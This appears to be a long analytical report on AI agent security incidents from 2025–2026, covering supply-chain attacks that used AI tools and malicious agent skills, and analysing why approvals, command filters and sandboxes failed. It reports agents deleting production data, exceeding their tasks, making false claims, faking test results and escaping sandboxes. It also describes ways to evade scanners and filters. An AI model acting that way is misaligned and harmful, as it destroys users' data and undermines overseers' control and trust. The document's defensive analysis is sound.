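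In an earlier version of the bulletin, AWS said that someone had attempted a code change and that the issue had not affected end users (copy under the same title at thenote.app, 2025). In the July 25 version, AWS acknowledges that it distributed the malicious code to customers and tells them to remove it. The case counts as an attack attempt.

By using the agent, the attacker avoided writing the deletion code. A few sentences of English could have told it to find whatever files and cloud resources a particular user had. But the extension already ran with the user's privileges and could have issued delete commands itself. The attack failed at the step that relied on the agent.

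### Nx malware that searched with the victim's own AI tools

Nx is a build tool for JavaScript projects and is downloaded millions of times a week. In late August 2025, an attacker published eight altered versions of it on npm, along with altered versions of some plugins.

BeyondMachines traces the break-in to a flaw introduced on August 21 in one of the project's automated GitHub jobs. The attacker opened a pull request with a title written so that the job would run it as code, and obtained a token for publishing Nx. This resembles the attack Khan described for Cline, except that no model had to read the title. Socket's *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* adds that the attacker published straight to npm without changing the source code on GitHub, so a programmer reviewing the code there would have found nothing wrong.

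A script ran as soon as someone installed an altered version. It used the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q, if the computer had them, to search the disk for sensitive data. It then posted the stolen data in a new public repository in the victim's GitHub account, where anyone could download it.

BeyondMachines reports that the cloud security company Wiz found over 1,000 valid GitHub tokens, dozens of valid cloud and npm credentials, and about 20,000 leaked files. A second wave began on August 28, when someone apparently used stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public. Wiz counted over 190 affected users and organizations and over 3,000 repositories (The Hacker News, 2025). It could not tell whether the same attacker was responsible, because the first wave had made the tokens public.

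### How much of the Nx theft needed AI

StepSecurity called the Nx attack the first known case of malware using developers' AI tools and wrote that it turned them into "reconnaissance and exfiltration agents." "Exfiltration" seems too strong, because the AI tools searched for data but the malware's script posted it to GitHub.

Much of the searching did not need a model either. A program normally inherits its user's environment variables, and SSH keys and Git settings are usually in standard folders. The script also needed access to the victim's GitHub account to post anything. A model may have been more useful for finding cryptocurrency wallets and files of secrets in unusual places, but ordinary malware has long searched disks by file name. OSV's *MAL-2025-41443* (2025), which reproduces the official advisory, summarizes the malware as code that scans the file system, collects credentials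 and posts them to GitHub. The summary does not mention AI.

Using AI tools also made the attack less predictable, because the victim had to have one installed and logged in, and the model could refuse. Snyk notes that the script tried several tools. The attacker may have wanted to avoid writing search code, or hoped that security software would ignore a familiar developer tool reading files.

Wiz's totals do not separate what the AI tools found from what the script collected directly, so the AI tools' exact share is unknown. But the second wave depended on GitHub tokens, which a script can take without a model, so most of the documented harm would probably have occurred even if none of the victims had used AI.

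### An email tool with a hidden recipient

Companies use Postmark to send email such as invoices and password resets. In September 2025, a developer published postmark-mcp on npm, an MCP server that let agents send email through Postmark. According to Koi, the security company that reported the backdoor, the developer had copied the code from Postmark's own GitHub project. Postmark said it had nothing to do with the package and had not previously published its MCP server on npm, so the name was free.

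The first 15 versions worked as advertised. In version 1.0.16, the developer added a single line that sent a blind copy of every email to an address he controlled. An agent passed the server a recipient, subject and text, and the server then added the extra recipient. The agent received only confirmation that the email had been sent. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) confirms that the package turned malicious in that version.

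A model that resisted every prompt injection would still have leaked the mail, because nobody had given it misleading instructions. The same line of code would have worked in any email library. Koi argues that MCP servers are unlike ordinary packages because agents call them hundreds of times a day without checking anything, but programs that call email libraries don't check either. The agents mattered mainly because people wanted them to send email and installed a stranger's package to make that possible.

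### Downloads and victims

Koi used download counts to estimate how many emails the developer received, and says the result is guesswork. It started with 1,500 downloads a week, guessed that 20% were in active use, and treated each of those as one organization, which gave 300. If each organization sent 10 to 50 emails a day, the developer would have received 3,000 to 15,000 a day.

Even the starting figure is doubtful. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the developer uploaded the package on September 15 and that it had 1,643 downloads in total. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* dates Koi's report to September 25. The package was about ten days old by then, too new to have a steady weekly download rate or to be the trusted part of developers' routines that Koi describes.

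The total also includes downloads of the 15 harmless versions. As with the Cline release, automated systems may account for many of the rest, and some people who downloaded the package may never have used it to send an email. The total can also understate how many people were affected, because one installation at a company that emails thousands of customers would expose all of them. Neither Koi nor Postmark names a victim, although the backdoor was real and theft is likely.

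Downloads would be just as poor a guide in the other two cases. Everyone who updated to Amazon Q 1.84.0 received hostile code, but AWS found that it had changed nothing in their systems. For Nx, nobody has to estimate from downloads, because Wiz could examine the repositories where the malware published what it stole.

### Fake prerequisites in OpenClaw's skill registry

OpenClaw, the agent that the altered Cline release installed, was formerly called Clawdbot and then Moltbot. It runs on the user's own computer, and users typically give it access to a shell and their files, and often to their email and chat accounts. It became very popular in early 2026, and people extended it with skills from ClawHub, a public registry.

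A skill is mostly written instructions, sometimes with scripts. According to *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), an agent loads a skill's full text into its prompt when the skill's description seems useful for the task. Whoever writes the skill therefore writes part of the agent's instructions.

At first, anyone whose GitHub account was at least a week old could publish a skill. Antiy CERT's *ClawHavoc*, a report by a Chinese antivirus company's response team, dates the first malicious skill to January 27, 2026. Four days later, seven accounts released 386 malicious skills. Koi (2026) disclosed the campaign on February 1 and named it ClawHavoc.

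The skills were disguised as useful tools. Koi's initial list includes 111 for cryptocurrency, 57 for YouTube, and 29 with names resembling that of ClawHub's own command-line tool. Their documentation looked professional but listed another program as a supposed prerequisite. Windows users were told to download a password-protected archive, which automated scanners could not inspect. Mac users were told to paste a command into the terminal. That command installed Atomic Stealer, malware that criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It steals saved passwords, browser data, SSH keys and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet.

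Investigators disagree about who carried out these steps. Koi and Antiy CERT describe users who believed the documentation and ran the installer or command themselves, while Unit 42 writes that the skills instructed the agent to run it. Either could have happened, since the user and the agent may both read the same text. If users pasted the command, this was an old scam moved to ClawHub, in which a web page persuades people to paste a command that supposedly fixes a problem, but if agents ran it, the attacker didn't have to fool a person. Logs from victims' computers could show who ran the command.

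The agent's role is clearer in a few other skills. Koi found two tools for the betting site Polymarket that contained working search code and a hidden line that gave the attacker access to the computer whenever someone used the search. A supposed weather skill sent out OpenClaw's configuration file, which can contain keys to paid AI services.

Unit 42 later found two skills that would be pointless without an agent. One, called money-radar, offered advice on banks and brokers. Its instructions required the agent to fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website before answering any financial question, and always to use the referral links there, which earned the publisher money. The other, letssendit, directed agents to pool cryptocurrency in the publisher's wallet so that he could buy a new token cheaply before the agents received any. Unit 42 does not say how many agents took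 part or how much anyone lost.

### Screening and its limits

After the first reports, ClawHub let users report skills and automatically hid any that three people had reported. It also began scanning skills with VirusTotal, a service that combines many antivirus engines, and with its own review system, ClawScan.

In May 2026, Unit 42 found a skill for traders that used the same fake prerequisite as ClawHavoc and had passed ClawHub's automated checks. Another skill contained a malicious command followed by 22 megabytes of padding, which made the file larger than many scanners will process, and VirusTotal reported it as clean.

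Checking a component at upload is also of limited use if it can change later. The publisher of money-radar could change its recommendations by editing the list on his website, and postmark-mcp was harmless until its sixteenth version. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) found a related weakness in two other skill marketplaces, which link to projects on GitHub instead of storing copies. If a project's owner changes their account name, an attacker may be able to register the old name and put a different skill at the same address. Seven projects, with a total of 121 skills, were vulnerable to this. The researchers reserved the account names so that nobody else could use them.

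### Why the counts of malicious skills differ

Published figures for malicious skills on ClawHub range from 76 skills to more than 40% of the registry. The lowest comes from *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), by researchers at Snyk.

| Source | Result | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Koi, February 1 | 341 of 2,857 skills | Malicious skills in an audit of the whole registry, each validated by a researcher |
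| Koi, February 16 | 824 of over 10,700 skills | The same audit, continued as the registry grew |
| Antiy CERT, February 5 | 1,184 packages | Malicious packages in the registry's whole history, including removed ones |
| Bitdefender, according to Unit 42 | About 17% of a sample | Skills with malicious payloads in the first weeks |
| *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* | 76 skills | Cases confirmed by hand, with copies counted separately |
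| Holzbauer and colleagues, March | 16.7% to 41.9% of skills | Alerts from four different scanners |
| Koc and colleagues, May 31 | 206 of 67,453 skills | Skills that ClawScan judged malicious |

Some of these differences are easy to explain. Snyk's figure of 76 is a minimum because its researchers did not have time to check everything their scanner had flagged. Antiy CERT's total is higher than Koi's partly because it includes packages that ClawHub had already removed. Two accounts had uploaded 1,067 of Antiy's 1,184 packages, so there were far fewer attackers than skills. Kumar and colleagues' registry would count the whole campaign once, however many packages it included.

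The share of ClawHub skills that Koi found malicious fell from 12% to under 8% within about two weeks. Koi's count of malicious skills more than doubled in that time, but the registry grew faster. By the end of May, the malicious share was 0.3%, according to ClawScan. This does not contradict Koi's figures, because ClawHub had by then removed or marked the skills from the early campaign and grown to more than twenty times its size at Koi's first audit.

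The high percentages come from automated scanners, which often flag skills for what they could do. Many legitimate skills run commands or handle credentials. Holzbauer and colleagues compared a sample of 2,887 flagged skills with the rest of each skill's GitHub project, and only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. This is good evidence that scanners raise many false alarms, but the sample excluded ClawHub, whose skills have no such project to compare them with, so the 0.52% figure can't be used to estimate how many of ClawHub's skills were malicious.

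Scanners also look for different things. Koc and colleagues, of the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, compared VirusTotal, NVIDIA's SkillSpector, and a search for risky code patterns. Of the skills that at least one scanner flagged, 82% were flagged by only one. VirusTotal mainly looks for known malware in files, and it flagged 150 of the 206 skills that ClawScan judged malicious. SkillSpector mainly examines what the instructions would allow an agent to do. It flagged almost half of all skills, but only 14 of those 206. One skill that openly copies the user's meeting notes to local files received a risk score of 100 from SkillSpector and a clean verdict from ClawScan.

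A language model produces ClawScan's verdicts and no person has confirmed most of them, so they are not a firm standard either. A "malicious" verdict also doesn't always mean that a skill harms its user. One skill received it for promoting ways around captchas and bot detection, which mainly harms the websites the agent visits.

Figures can also change meaning as people repeat them. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, gives ClawHub a "malicious-skill rate" of 36.8%. Holzbauer and colleagues cite what appears to be the same figure as the share of skills with lesser flaws, such as API keys left in the code. Their figure comes from a Snyk study of 3,984 skills on ClawHub and another marketplace. Snyk's own headline may have caused the confusion, because it mentions 1,467 malicious payloads, a number equal to 36.8% of 3,984.

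### Exposed installations and CVE-2026-25253

In early February, Antiy CERT found 60 malicious skills from one account still available on ClawHub. They had been downloaded 14,285 times in total, an average of about 240 each. The total may include downloads by researchers examining the skills, and downloading a skill did not by itself infect a computer if the user or the agent still had to install the fake prerequisite.

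Holzbauer and colleagues also cite a count of 55,561 OpenClaw installations that the search engine Shodan found on the internet. An attacker can try to connect to these directly, but the count does not show how many would give them access or how many have been compromised. It also does not measure exposure to malicious skills, which work just as well on computers that cannot be reached from the internet.

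CVE-2026-25253 was a flaw in OpenClaw itself. In versions before 2026.1.29, OpenClaw's control page accepted a server address from a link, connected to that server automatically and sent it the token that controls the agent. An attacker who got a user to open such a link could take the token and use it to command the agent. Because the user's browser made the connection, the attack could also reach installations that Shodan would not find. The flaw was a conventional web vulnerability and involved no prompt injection, but it was serious because the token controlled a program with shell access. Holzbauer and colleagues mention another flaw, ClawJacked, since fixed, that let an attacker take over OpenClaw through a connection on the user's machine.

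None of these figures measures how many OpenClaw users lost passwords or money. Counting those users would be much harder than counting Nx victims, because Atomic Stealer sends stolen data to the criminals' own servers.

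## Agents that delete data or exceed their task without an attacker

An AI agent can destroy a user's data even when no malicious skill, package or email is involved. In the best-known cases of 2025 and 2026, a user gave an agent an ordinary task, such as tidying a folder or fixing a test setup, and the agent deleted or overwrote data the user wanted to keep.

In these cases, the agent usually meets an obstacle, such as a failed command, and continues on a false assumption about the system, for instance that a folder exists or that a deletion will affect only test data. It also has a credential, or the user's own privileges, that allow far more than the task requires. It then takes a step that is hard to undo. Zhong and colleagues' 290 reports of file misuse suggest that such failures are fairly common, but only a few cases include enough detail to follow from start to finish.

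### Replit's production database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's agent and posting about it on X. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted data from the app's live production database during a "code and action freeze", when nothing in production was supposed to change. The deleted records covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent later wrote that it had panicked when its queries came back empty.

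Most of this comes from Lemkin's posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data, which he called unacceptable. Replit did not yet separate development and production databases automatically, so the agent could reach live data. The freeze was apparently just an instruction, because Masad said Replit was still building a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything.

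The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin wrote in posts reproduced by LatestLY that he tried one anyway and it worked. The loss was temporary, but it could have become permanent if he had believed the agent's false statement and started over.

Masad announced that Replit was rolling out separate databases for development and production, and NDTV reports that he also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. In October, Replit (2025) began keeping deleted databases for seven days so that support staff could restore them on request. Separating the databases is probably the most useful of these changes, because an agent that cannot reach the live database cannot delete it, whatever the user's instructions. A planning mode protects only users who turn it on.

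### Gemini CLI and the folder that did not exist

In the same month, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager who was trying out Gemini CLI, asked it to rename a folder and move its contents into a new subfolder. According to a news article in the AI Incident Database, the agent correctly reported that it could not rename the folder it was working in, and it proposed creating a new folder and moving the files there. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent did not detect the failure and began moving the files.

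According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, moving the files overwrote all but one of them. This probably happened because a move command can treat a missing folder's name as a new name for the file. Each file then replaces the one moved before it, and only the last survives. Gupta reported that attempts to reverse the damage failed.

Narrower permissions would not have helped, because an agent needs write access to move files. The agent could have checked that the new folder existed before using it, or copied the files and deleted the originals afterwards. Gupta published what he said was a full log of the session, so others can check the order of the commands without relying on the agent's description of them. He was only experimenting, or "kicking the tires," as described by Vanlightly, an engineer who analyzed the Replit and Gemini cases.

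### A deleted drive and an inbox

Google's code editor Antigravity caused a larger loss on November 27, 2025. A developer known publicly as Tassos M. needed to restart a server for his app, which meant clearing its cache, and asked the agent to do it. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433*, the agent ran a deletion command on the root of his D: drive instead of the project's cache folder. TechRadar's *Google’s Antigravity AI deleted a developer’s drive and then apologized* adds that he was using Turbo mode, which lets the agent run commands without waiting for approval.

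The agent suggested recovery software, but the developer said recovery largely failed. Windows Central describes an 11-minute video he posted of the damage. The video supports his claim that the files were gone, but it can't show why the agent chose the wrong path. Google said it was investigating.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, connected an OpenClaw agent to her email. She had told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she said so. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which a harness shortens a long conversation to fit the model's prompt, usually by replacing the older parts with a summary. Yue wrote that the agent lost her original instruction in the process.

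Willison describes a screenshot in which Yue told the agent at 6:01 p.m. not to do that and by 6:03 was writing "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands, including one with a comment about getting all the remaining old messages to "nuke" them. She reportedly had to end the program on the computer that hosted it, which worked because it did not depend on how the model processed her messages.

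Yue suggested that the agent had lost her instruction, but she was not certain. In a follow-up quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she said she had tried to remove every instruction telling the agent to be proactive and might have missed one. The summary that replaced the earlier conversation would show whether her instruction had survived. Reports also differ on how far the agent got. Windows Central's headline describes it rapidly deleting her inbox, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt.

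### Kiro and the AWS outage

AWS Cost Explorer, which shows Amazon's cloud customers their spending, had an outage in December 2025. Amazon and the Financial Times agree that an engineer was using Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, but disagree about the cause.

Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes, and that it determined the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours. Employees said AI tools had the same permissions as the engineer using them, and that the engineers had not required the usual approval from a second person. Some also described an earlier outage involving Amazon Q Developer. A senior employee called the outages small but "entirely foreseeable".

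Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It said the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that it received no customer inquiries about it. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, the region was in mainland China, and Amazon said Kiro asks for authorization by default. Amazon had told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

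These accounts can be reconciled. In its published reply, Amazon does not deny that Kiro deleted the environment. Kiro chose to delete it, and a role with too many permissions made that possible. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have done the same, but that doesn't show that an engineer would have been as likely to. Amazon now requires peer review for production access, which is sensible whether the cause was the agent or its permissions.

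The second outage is harder to assess. Amazon first told the Financial Times that user error was the cause "in both instances" and that the second had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. It later published a reply calling the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false." Both statements could be true if the event affected an internal system or another part of Amazon. Reuters placed both outages in December, but the Financial Times dated only the Cost Explorer outage to that month.

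A similar dispute followed in March 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that internal Amazon documents had originally named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". Citing CNBC, it also reported that someone removed the reference before a meeting about the incidents. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI had not caused it. The reporting does not establish whether the deletion was a correction or an attempt to protect Amazon's products.

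### PocketOS: one request deletes a volume

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post on X that the founder, Jer Crane, wrote about 30 hours later, before he knew whether he would get the data back.

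The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, hit a credential mismatch during a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate setup for testing changes. To fix the mismatch, it set out to delete a storage volume on the cloud platform Railway.

That required a Railway token, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domain names and had not realized it could do anything else. The agent sent Railway one API request with the token and the volume's identifier. Railway immediately deleted the volume, which held the production database, without asking for confirmation. Crane says this took nine seconds.

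Railway kept the volume's backups on the volume itself, so they could help if someone damaged the data but not if the volume was lost. Railway's *Backups* documentation describes daily, weekly and monthly backups that Railway keeps for between 6 and 89 days. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the companies had no record of their bookings. Crane restored the old backup and spent the day helping his customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Much of the harm fell on small businesses that had no part in the decision to use an agent.

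### How much power the token had

Crane writes that Railway's tokens have no scopes and that each one gives full control. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes that customers can limit a token to one workspace, project or environment. Crane's token covered his entire account. Abdelwahab concedes that the token creation process did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest way to create a token gave more access than the work required.

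Crane's claim is therefore too broad, although he has a point about limiting which operations a token can perform. The limits Abdelwahab describes for ordinary tokens restrict where a token works, so they could not have given Crane the token he needed, one that could manage domains but not delete storage. A token restricted to the staging environment would probably still have prevented the loss, if Railway treated the volume as part of production.

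Abdelwahab also argues that agents differ from the scripts Railway built its API for, because a script repeats what a person wrote, while an agent acts on its own interpretation of a task, which can drift. An agent also tends to keep going after a mistake, when a person might stop and ask for help. In one case that fits this description, a Claude Code agent deleted DataTalks.Club's production database in March 2026 while trying to remove duplicates it had created by mistake (Chandler, 2026, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*).

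### Recovery and the 48-hour delay

Railway recovered the data, as Crane announced in a post quoted by Tom's Hardware in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). According to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, Crane told ABC News that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had it restored within 30 minutes of finding out, and Cooper gave the same figure. A Railway employee told Chandler that much of the earlier delay happened because a support engineer thought a colleague was already handling the request.

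Abdelwahab explains that Railway also keeps off-site backups for disasters such as a data center failure. He says the deletion made the customer's own backups "look unavailable" in Railway's interface. That wording somewhat understates the problem, because Railway's remedy was to delay the deletion of backups as well.

Railway already let users recover a volume for 48 hours after deleting it through the dashboard, a safeguard known as soft deletion, but deletions through the API were immediate. Railway knew about this difference. In its support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), about a volume deleted on April 13, an employee tells another customer that API deletions are permanent and that the documentation says so.

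Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), from May 1, announced the same 48-hour delay for volumes deleted through the API. Abdelwahab writes that the problem therefore "can’t happen moving forward". That is true of this particular request, but an agent with access to the database could still delete the records inside it, and the delay would not restore them. Crane asked for a stricter measure, a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete. This would prevent the outage as well as the loss, but it would also block automated jobs that have good reason to delete volumes.

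After the DataTalks.Club deletion, the site's founder, Alexey Grigorev, also concentrated on recovery. He added backups in more places, daily tests that they could be restored, and settings that block deletion, none of which changed the agent. AWS had restored his database within a day, after he paid for faster support.

### Where press accounts of PocketOS differ

Abdelwahab says PocketOS has all its data back. Crane's later announcement and Railway's statements supersede his first post, which he wrote when he had only a three-month-old backup. Two accounts still match that first post. Chandler writes that PocketOS ultimately recovered from the old backup, and Techzine reports that it could not fully recover the data from recent months. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* describes the missing reservations but not the recovery.

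Accounts of the agent's instructions also differ. Chandler says the agent ignored a ban on destructive or irreversible commands. The agent quoted a narrower rule to Crane, which banned destructive git commands, such as a forced overwrite of a project's history, unless the user asked for them. Git is a program that tracks changes to code, and a request to delete a Railway volume is not a git command. The agent argued that the deletion was far worse than anything the rule named, and Crane later shortened the rule to a ban on destructive operations.

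Crane says his project had other safety rules, and the agent also quoted one against guessing. The agent still exceeded its task, because nobody had asked it to delete anything. But the case is weaker evidence that a model will ignore an explicit ban than the headlines suggest. It also shows how hard it is to list forbidden commands in advance, since whoever wrote the git rule probably wasn't thinking of cloud storage.

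### Where each case fits the sequence

| Case | Obstacle | False belief | Access | Damaging step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Empty query results, according to the agent | Unclear | Live data, from a development task | Deleted data that a rollback restored |
| Gemini CLI | It could not rename its own folder | The new folder existed | The user's files, as the task required | Overwrote all but one file |
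| Antigravity | None reported | Unclear | The whole drive | Deleted the drive's contents |
| OpenClaw | Inbox too large for the prompt | It could act without approval, if Yue is right | The whole inbox | Deleted mail or tried to |
| Kiro | An unspecified problem | Unclear | A role broader than expected | Deleted an environment, according to the Financial Times |
| PocketOS | Credential mismatch | Deletion would affect only staging, according to the agent | A token for the whole account | Deleted the production volume |

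The agent's access and the damaging step are the best documented because they leave traces that people can check, such as a token's scope or a missing file. The evidence for what the agent had assumed is much weaker. In the PocketOS case it comes from the agent's own explanation, as does the evidence for the obstacle in the Replit case.

### Why a confession is not a record of causes

After each of these two deletions, the user asked the agent to explain itself, and news reports called the answer a confession. Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and, when asked to score the damage, rated it 95 out of 100 on a scale of data catastrophes, according to Tom's Hardware. Crane presented the PocketOS answer as the agent's admission "on the record". Some security professionals read it the same way. In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, Darren Guccione of Keeper Security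 calls the explanation revealing because the agent "articulated that it guessed" and bypassed its rules.

There is reason to be cautious about the agent's explanation of why it deleted the volume. When Crane asked for one, the model generated a reply to fit the text in its prompt, which would normally include the rules and the earlier tool calls. The model could correctly state that it had sent a deletion request because the request was in that text, but the prompt contained no record of the computation that had produced the request. A different model that had deleted nothing could have written much the same apology from the same text.

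The way a user asks an agent to explain a deletion also influences its answer. A user who has just lost a database is likely to ask accusingly, and the prompt already contains a list of rules the agent can admit to breaking. The agent would probably go through them one by one and say it broke them all, whether or not the rules had any influence on the deletion.

The PocketOS agent's explanation may still be correct, since an agent that wrongly assumed the volume belonged to staging would have behaved the same way. But the explanation adds little to what the request already suggests, and the Replit case shows how confidently an agent can state something false. Lemkin could test the Replit agent's claim that a rollback was impossible, but nobody can test in the same way whether it "panicked". For this reason, The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advised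 readers to be skeptical of the details.

Better evidence would start with the complete log, including any text the model generated before the deletion. Unlike an apology written afterwards, that text was part of the prompt when the model produced the deletion request, so it could have influenced the request. Crane's post includes the request and the apology but not the text before them. An investigator could also repeat the task many times on a copy of the system, changing one thing at a time, such as the wording of the git rule. Nakibly and Babo did something similar when they removed the hidden comments from GitHub issues and reran the models.

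Engineers can often prevent this kind of damage without knowing why an agent causes it. Separate databases would have protected Lemkin's data whether the agent had panicked, misread a query result or produced an unlikely command.

### Tests that reached outside systems

In July and August 2026, AI developers disclosed that agents under test had entered other organizations' systems, again without an attacker directing them. According to TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), OpenAI reported that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' production systems, one of which went unnoticed for months. Meta said its Muse Spark 1.1 model had breached another company's systems, and researchers found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese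 developer Moonshot AI, had left its test environment to look up answers. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that an Anthropic model had created fake online identities to try to persuade a developer to approve malicious code. In at least the OpenAI and Meta cases, the agents were taking cybersecurity tests that involved hacking, but the organizations they broke into were not part of the tests.

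## Why approvals, command filters and sandboxes did not prevent harm

In several of these cases, a control was supposed to stop the agent. Lemkin had declared a freeze, Crane's project had safety rules, and Antigravity could have waited for approval if its user had not chosen Turbo mode. Zhong and colleagues, whose 290 reports of file misuse were cited earlier, also studied why such controls fail.

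### What the 290 reports contain

Of the 290 reports, 205 are GitHub issues, and the rest come from social media, product forums, blog posts and the US National Vulnerability Database. Zhong and colleagues left out duplicates and cases in which the user had asked for the destructive action. They classed 158 as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as exploits with a demonstrated attack, and 83 as weaknesses, meaning flaws that nobody had shown to cause damage. They labeled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and then reviewed its output.

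The findings on impact come from the 207 incidents and exploits, excluding reports that lacked the relevant detail. Harm outside the project folder affected system files (15% of reports), the user's other files (14%) or secrets (13%). While installing an MCP server, one agent corrupted the settings file and then deleted it, along with every server's configuration and tokens.

In 68% of cases the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In 21% it recognized the damage and apologized, and in 11% it gave a false account, for instance by generating fake test results. The study calls these false accounts lying, though a bug report can hardly establish intent. Either way, users can't rely on an agent to tell them that it has damaged something. Most users (83%) noticed the harm immediately, and another 10% found it later.

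Users could not fully recover their data in 40% of cases, and in more than half of those they lost all of it. They recovered it with substantial effort in 29% of cases and easily in 31%. The share of permanent losses is probably lower for agents in general, because users who can restore a file in a minute have little reason to report the loss.

### Causes in the model, the harness and the user's review

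Zhong and colleagues looked for causes in all 290 reports, and one report can have several. For example, if an agent deletes the wrong folder, a filter misses the command and the user has turned off approval prompts, the report counts under all three causes.

| Cause | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Model** | **168** | |
| Wrong action | 130 | Deleting files the user wanted archived |
| Instructions not followed | 56 | Skipping a rule about file paths |
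| Prompt injection | 21 | Leaking a key after reading a web page |
| **Harness** | **218** | |
| Guardrail failure | 147 | Missing a deletion that used an unlisted command |
| Rigid policy | 130 | Allowing every change inside the project |
| **User's review** | **105** | |
| Automatic approval | 80 | Turning off all prompts |
| Uninformative prompt | 31 | Approving a script without seeing its contents |

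The harness appears most often partly because the study counts weakness reports. Such a report may describe a filter gap that no agent has yet gone through, and it adds to the harness total but not to the model's.

Prompt injection is a cause in only 7% of the reports. That figure probably understates the risk, since people can't report leaks they don't notice, but a defense against injection alone would still not address most of the reported problems.

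### Written instructions

A user can tell an agent to put quotation marks around every file path, so that a folder called "Holiday photos" is read as one name instead of two. In 38 reports, the agent ignored an instruction of some kind, sometimes after acknowledging it.

In 28 reports, the instruction had dropped out of the prompt when the harness compacted a long session, as Yue suspected had happened with her OpenClaw agent. More training can make a model follow instructions more reliably, but not instructions it no longer receives. The harness could restore the user's rules after each compaction, but the agent could still ignore them.

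### Command filters

Antigravity's agent could read a forbidden credentials file through the shell because the rule against reading it covered the agent's file-reading tool but not shell commands. Zhong and colleagues found the same gap in 77 reports.

Harness makers add filters that compare each shell command with a list of patterns. Codex had 120 such rules in 4,700 lines of code when Zhong and colleagues examined it, and Copilot in VS Code had 122. No list can cover every program that can delete a file. If a filter blocks rm, the usual command for deleting files, the agent can still delete a file with one line of Python or the delete option of a search command.

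Filters also fail on commands that look safe. The same move command that probably overwrote Gupta's files in Gemini CLI would have been harmless if the destination folder had existed. In 52 reports, a filter failed because it did not check a command's effect.

### Sandboxes and fixed permissions

A sandbox works regardless of how a command is worded, which makes it stronger than a filter, but its boundary is hard to draw correctly. For example, a program's test suite may need to write a temporary file outside the project, which the sandbox will block. The harness then offers to rerun the tests without the sandbox. A user who gets this offer at every test run may eventually turn the sandbox off. Reported cases include blocked tests, builds and access to graphics processors.

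In the versions Zhong and colleagues compared, Codex and Cursor turned their sandboxes on by default but could fall back to running without them. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Copilot had sandboxes that users had to turn on, and OpenCode had no sandbox.

An active sandbox also doesn't protect the files inside it, which for many programmers are the ones that matter most. An agent that can edit a project can also delete it. Whether an agent tries to get out of the sandbox depends partly on the model. In Anthropic's tests with a deliberately weakened sandbox, Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside it in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

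Fixed permissions have a similar problem, because nobody knows in advance which files a task will need. Codex, OpenCode and Cursor let the agent change anything in the project, and some agents overwrote credential files or loosened the editor's security settings. Stricter rules can block legitimate work, which leads users to turn them off. One Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

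### Approval prompts

Approval prompts are meant to catch whatever the other controls miss, but they depend on the user understanding the command. Zhong and colleagues asked Codex to replace the word "hello" in a file one folder above the project. The approval prompt showed a script of several lines that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched the result. It also had an option to skip future prompts for "sed -i", a command that edits files in place. A user who chose that option would have approved all later edits by that command, to any file.

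Short commands can be just as opaque. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it means approving whatever the script contains.

A single session can produce hundreds of approval prompts, nearly all for harmless actions, so users get used to saying yes. Some then approve without reading, and others switch to a mode that approves everything, often called YOLO ("you only live once") mode. In 80 reports, the action was approved automatically. Blaming those users is a little unfair, since reading every prompt carefully would take up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

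### Checking changes after a command has run

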